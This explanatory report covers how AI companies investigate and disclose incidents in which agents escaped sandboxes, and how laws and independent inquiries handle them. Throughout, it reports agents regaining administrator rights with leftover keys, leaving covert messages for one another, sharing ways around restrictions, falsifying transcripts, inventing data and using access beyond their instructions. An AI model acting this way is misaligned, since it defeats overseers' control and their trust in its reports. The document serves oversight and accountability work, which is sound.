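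Even a long attack test can miss a real risk of escape. Suppose an evaluation will run 1,000 agents for a day, and a trial attack of the same size produces no escapes. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true average is still about three escapes per evaluation. Lowering that limit to one escape in ten evaluations would take 30 trials of that size, all without an escape. This assumes that the trial agents try as hard as the real ones and that nothing changes between the trials and the evaluation.

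So the closure test also needs to cover what happens when the barrier fails. An engineer can send a harmless request from inside the sandbox to an outside address that the company controls, and the barrier should stop it. The engineer then opens the barrier in a test copy and repeats the request, which should set off an alarm and end the run without human help.

Finally, somebody who is not waiting for the test results should approve the restart, begin with a small number of runs and keep the action open while watching them. OpenAI did not know about the flaws that agents used on 8 July, and these requirements might not have uncovered them. But disconnecting the server from the internet would have closed that route whichever flaw the agents found.

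Later events showed the need for two more checks. On 19 July, agents from a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server, and used it to regain administrator rights. A repair is incomplete until someone has replaced every credential the agents could have copied and removed what they left behind. The second check is an independent count of running copies. OpenAI found a version of the research model still running six days after it had reported the whole family shut down, and such a count might have caught it sooner.

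### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Its text also appears, unchanged, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Clause 10.2 covers corrective action after a "nonconformity", which means a failure to meet a requirement. The organisation must:

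- control and correct the problem, and deal with its consequences
- determine the causes, and whether similar problems exist or could occur
- carry out any action needed and review whether it was effective
- change the management system itself if necessary
- keep records of the problem, the actions and their results

Looking for similar problems may require a lookback scan, and checking whether corrective actions worked may require a closure test. Top management must also check the status of actions from its earlier reviews and examine trends in nonconformities and corrective actions.

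Clause 10.2 sets no deadline, no minimum strength for the action and no standard for evidence that it worked. A company could therefore record that it had rebuilt a server and that three attempts to get out had failed, then argue that it had complied.

The clause also applies only once someone recognises a nonconformity. If agents leave notes for one another and no rule forbids it, staff may see nothing to correct, even though the standard counts generally implied expectations as requirements. One of the standard's optional controls would help, a process for staff to report concerns with timely escalation to management and protection from reprisals. The team that noticed the message board in May needed such a process.

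### Whether reviews prevent repeats

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis for years, but there is little evidence that it prevents repeats. *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare*, a systematic review, argues that recurrence measures learning better than the total number of reported events, because that total also rises when staff report more. Its main example is surgery on the wrong part of the body. Despite repeated analysis of earlier cases, Dutch hospitals reported 60 cases between 2014 and 2016, and the United States has an estimated 1,300 to 2,700 a year. This suggests that hospitals learn too little, but it doesn't show that the reviews achieved nothing, since nobody knows how many cases there would have been without them.

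Few studies directly measure whether incidents recur after an investigation. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* examined research on local hospital investigations and found no study with comprehensive data on recurrence. One study reported that similar incidents happened again despite several investigations. In another, local managers rated 277 completed actions and judged that 84% had made things better or much better and that none had made things worse. Managers with a stake in those actions may have rated them generously. According to the 2026 paper *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, root-cause analysis is still recommended internationally, but researchers continue to question whether it prevents recurrence.

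Aviation is better at tracking what happens to recommendations. Under Annex 13, a country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to report what it has done or is considering, or why it will not act. The US National Transportation Safety Board also grades the responses to its recommendations and publishes whether each recommendation is open or closed. This shows which recommendations have been neglected, which most companies' internal action lists do not. But such tracking measures whether people acted, not how many accidents they prevented. Flying has become much safer, but aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, so the overall accident rate doesn't show how much investigations contributed.

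Little research on software operations measures how many postmortem actions teams complete, or whether the completed ones prevent repeat incidents. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on sorting and assigning faults, recommends that postmortems record lessons, the reasons for decisions and improvements to procedures. According to the review, these practices should shorten the time teams take to resolve incidents, but a team could get faster at resolving a recurring fault without preventing it. The repairs made after Google's disk-erasing outage helped three years later, which is encouraging, but this is a single case that the company chose to publish.

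No published study appears to measure whether post-incident reviews of AI systems reduce recurrence. Anthropic's regression tests come closest, but the lower scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are not evidence that its review worked. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, and it attributes the decline in that behaviour to training changes made independently of the review. Better records would be a start, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

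A company can't quickly tell whether its fixes are working by counting serious incidents, because it has so few. Suppose a company averages four a year and then has only two in a year. Even if nothing had improved, a year with two or fewer would occur about 24% of the time. Near misses provide more data. If blocked attempts to leave a sandbox fall from 400 to 300 per million runs, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The company would still have to check that the tasks were as hard as before and that the monitor had not become worse at detecting attempts.

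## Who investigates and what must be disclosed

A company that reviews its own incident chooses which records to examine, which questions to ask and how much of what it finds to publish. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing how it had detected and responded to the Hugging Face incident. The outside inquiry that METR and Redwood Research conducted at OpenAI did not cover that detection and response.

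### Four kinds of investigator

| Investigator | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team | Everything the company recorded | Knows the system best | Weak, since it may have to judge its own managers | The company decides |
| Hired security firm | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on intrusions, usually weaker on model behaviour | Limited, since the client pays | The client usually controls the report |
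| Independent evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | Strong on model behaviour | Better, but it needs the company's cooperation next time | Depends on the agreement |
| Public investigation body | Can compel evidence if the law allows | Has to hire or borrow it | Strongest | Can publish without the company's consent |

Several parties can investigate the same event. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Irregular, the partner that built Anthropic's faulty hacking tests, is running its own investigation alongside Anthropic's. Irregular knows those tests well, but it also missed some of the checks that would have exposed the fault.

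In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and publish its findings even if the airline objects. It uses the expertise of manufacturers and airlines to help establish the facts, but its own staff write the analysis. AI has no equivalent body. The closest American precedent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which published a critical report in 2024 on a breach of Microsoft's email service. It had no subpoena power, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

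### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI agreed terms with METR on 29 July 2026. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That is about 72 transcripts per person per day.

| Term | What METR reports |
| --- | --- |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, on the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the role of the test |
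| Out of scope | Any wider pattern, the behaviour's origins in training, the agents' willingness to do worse, the safeguards, the extent of the breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers "in some depth" |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers |
| Payment | None, but free computing credits, of which the team used about $400,000 worth |
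| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the public could read. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages, while the published one quotes up to 30 and paraphrases others. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

METR also disclosed in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

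Critics replied that nobody should call such an inquiry independent, because a company that dislikes the result can refuse access next time and meanwhile gets credit for openness. They also objected that three people were too few, and that the inquiry's dates excluded the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own servers on 19 July.

METR argues in its defence that outsiders are most valuable early, while a company is still working out what happened. It found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, and it got the second and third visits because its first reports had pointed out gaps in the data. Its report also states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it, so readers at least know whether redactions affected the findings.

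The published findings suggest that OpenAI did not dictate the conclusions. METR disagreed with OpenAI about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, and it reported that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts. OpenAI's control over the scope probably mattered more, because excluding a question prevents any findings that the company might want to redact. One excluded question was whether the misbehaviour belonged to a wider pattern. Nine days after METR published, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki. The last burst of edits there, on 1 and 2 July, fell within the period METR's investigation covered, but all seven of its questions were about the Hugging Face attack.

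### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In a proposal summarised by The Decoder, METR had already listed what a thorough inquiry would need. The table compares that list with the two agreements.

| What METR wants | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To run every model involved | Not the main one | Not stated |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | "Wide-ranging" access, including transcripts from outside the incident period |
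| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope | Not stated |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |

Anthropic announced its agreement in September and wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. The inquiry covers all four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, including the one Anthropic has studied least. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents by early December, so the better terms have been promised but not yet shown in practice.

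METR's later work on Anthropic shows that deeper access does not always give the public more evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR far more access but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

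METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for Anthropic, and describe in general terms what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the reasoning behind such judgements on trust.

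In October Anthropic also began giving METR ongoing access that does not depend on an incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. An evaluator already inside the company could start investigating the next incident without weeks of negotiation.

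Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, meaning that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies supply the model access and computing credits it needs. That is a form of operational dependence, which only a legal right of access would remove.

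### What the law requires

Several laws oblige companies to report certain incidents, whether or not they invite anyone to investigate. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Duty to analyse causes | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure; national authorities | Yes, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 |
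| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the general-purpose AI code, for the most advanced models | The same harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, under the code | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death after theft of a model's weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | No, only a short description | In force since January 2026 |
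| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours, to the state | No | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show compliance with Article 55. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the full code. After becoming aware of an incident, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

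The code also comes closest to requiring a post-incident review. A signatory must submit a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, and mention any related near misses it has found. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident with a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

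The Hugging Face attack probably fell under the code's five-day rule, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. If only the research prototype had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. But because the attack injured nobody, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the law's test for dangerous deception, which requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

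### The gap that the wiki exposed

All of these rules are harder to apply to the German wiki. The agents posted on a site that anyone could edit, so they did not clearly break in. The measurable harm was the time a volunteer spent deleting their posts. The agents used the site to share ways around their restrictions, so a regulator might consider California's category for deception, but would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had no duty to report any of it.

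Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. The Next Web finds the same gap in the European code. But it questions OpenAI's broader claim that there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment, because OpenAI has signed one that covers cases with serious consequences.

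OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki incident by distinguishing it from the Hugging Face attack. The attack had security consequences for another company, so OpenAI followed the usual procedure for a security incident. It treated the wiki incident as another example of misalignment, similar to ones it had already shared. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, reports that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and kept it secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face fallout. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

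Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI knew about the wiki edits before the Hugging Face attack and kept them out of the METR inquiry. He wants the law to make disclosure mandatory. Visits from OpenAI's network just before the edits stopped make it likely that somebody at OpenAI knew by late June, but not that senior managers did. OpenAI's distinction looks weaker in hindsight, because an agent that writes to strangers' websites without permission has already crossed the important boundary, even if the first site it reaches happens to be harmless.

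A law could close the gap by requiring disclosure when a model crosses a boundary, whether or not it causes harm. For example, it could cover any model that enters or writes to an outside system without permission, including during training and testing. Regulators could not read a separate report on every such case, because OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were already examining tens of thousands of episodes in September. A workable rule might require prompt reports of sustained or coordinated activity and regular counts of other cases, along with the number of runs searched so that regulators can interpret the counts.

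### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own process for investigating and disclosing incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks.

| Track | Time to public report |
| --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
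| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed limit reported |

OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay publication of the details. The company says it will lean towards disclosure when it is unsure how much a case matters. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

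The six incidents that OpenAI released with the process all came from training or evaluation:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into the summaries it kept of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found models that aimed to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source.
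- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up a company's earnings when it could not find the real figures.
- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites, in October and January, to obtain a citation or an image search.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through OpenAI's internal package server.
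- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, although their instructions limited them to local files.

Several of these cases would probably fit no legal reporting category, so the voluntary process reaches some that the law misses. But the oldest dated from the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. A limit of six business days helps only after somebody has recognised and flagged the case.

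The wiki episode can serve as a test of the new process. If an employee had flagged it on 22 June, the day the main wave of edits stopped, OpenAI would have published by 30 June on the fastest track, or by about 9 July on the middle track, two days before Hugging Face first lost data. OpenAI actually acknowledged the episode on 5 September, 75 days after the edits stopped. However, because the wiki belonged to a third party, OpenAI could have put the case on the slowest track without breaking its own rules.

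### Learning from other companies' incidents

The best argument for disclosure is that it can help other laboratories find incidents they missed. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found other break-ins. Anthropic then urged other laboratories to do the same.

Public databases spread such lessons more slowly and rarely contain enough detail to explain an incident. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a typical entry. Its summary, which an AI system wrote from press coverage, explains at some length that the event counts as an incident because the harm was real and the model's role was "pivotal", but it describes the cause only as a malfunction and a misinterpretation of the user's instructions and permissions. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would need to know about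 the missing sandbox, the disabled review and the mishandled folder variable, which OpenAI's head of Codex described separately.

Counts from such databases are also unreliable because one incident can have more than one entry. The German wiki incident, for example, has at least two entries in the OECD database.

METR's collection of incidents has better evidence behind it, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information. The Decoder reports that it covers 44 incidents. METR (2026) rates each incident on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness, which is what it did to avoid detection. These ratings help compare how bad incidents were, but they don't identify the cause. An agent could score high on both because of a flaw in training or because its task was impossible. To be useful for prevention, each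 entry would also need the setting, the model version, how people discovered the incident, and each suspected cause with the evidence for it.

#### Protected reporting

Much of the information about near misses in aviation comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

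An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would need some changes. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a licence, while an engineer who reports a model's behaviour is more likely to fear the employer, who in turn fears lawsuits and bad publicity. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but an incident such as an agent posting on a wiki would often not be serious enough to qualify.

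Anonymity would be harder to provide too. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a detailed report could identify its source to anyone in the field. The body that receives the reports could wait until several describe the same pattern, then publish a short warning. For example, the warning "Agents are using shared package servers to leave one another messages" would have been enough for other laboratories to check their own servers, without naming anyone.

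### Candour, liability and security

A frank review can expose the company that writes it to legal costs. OpenAI's admission that early signals "should have" led to an earlier response helped engineers elsewhere, but it also helped anyone who might sue the company. According to The Next Web, 15 American states have demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face hack be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating.

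Companies sometimes have a law firm commission the technical investigation to try to keep the report out of court, but this does not always work. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without the lawsuit. A cautious lawyer may respond by asking investigators to write less down, which means the engineers lose the analysis too.

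American aviation law separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who is liable. Passengers can sue an airline and use the underlying facts, but they cannot use the NTSB's report on probable cause as evidence in a claim for damages. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's causal analysis while leaving the logs, dates and decisions available to the people the company harmed. The protection should depend on prompt reporting and complete records. Otherwise a company could hide an incident for months and claim the protection once outsiders found it.

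Security is a good reason to withhold some details for a time, because a full account of an attack can show others how to repeat it. But companies can disclose more than they sometimes suggest. OpenAI allowed METR 30 verbatim passages of reasoning from a research model whose training it wanted to keep secret. Anthropic released the transcript of Claude Mythos 5's attack so that other researchers could check and extend its analysis.

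A company could give a public authority, in confidence, material that it cannot safely publish. The authority would need people who can interpret the material, a lot of computing power, and models that are not blocked from processing it. METR's investigators could do their analysis only after OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the usual blocks on hacking material.
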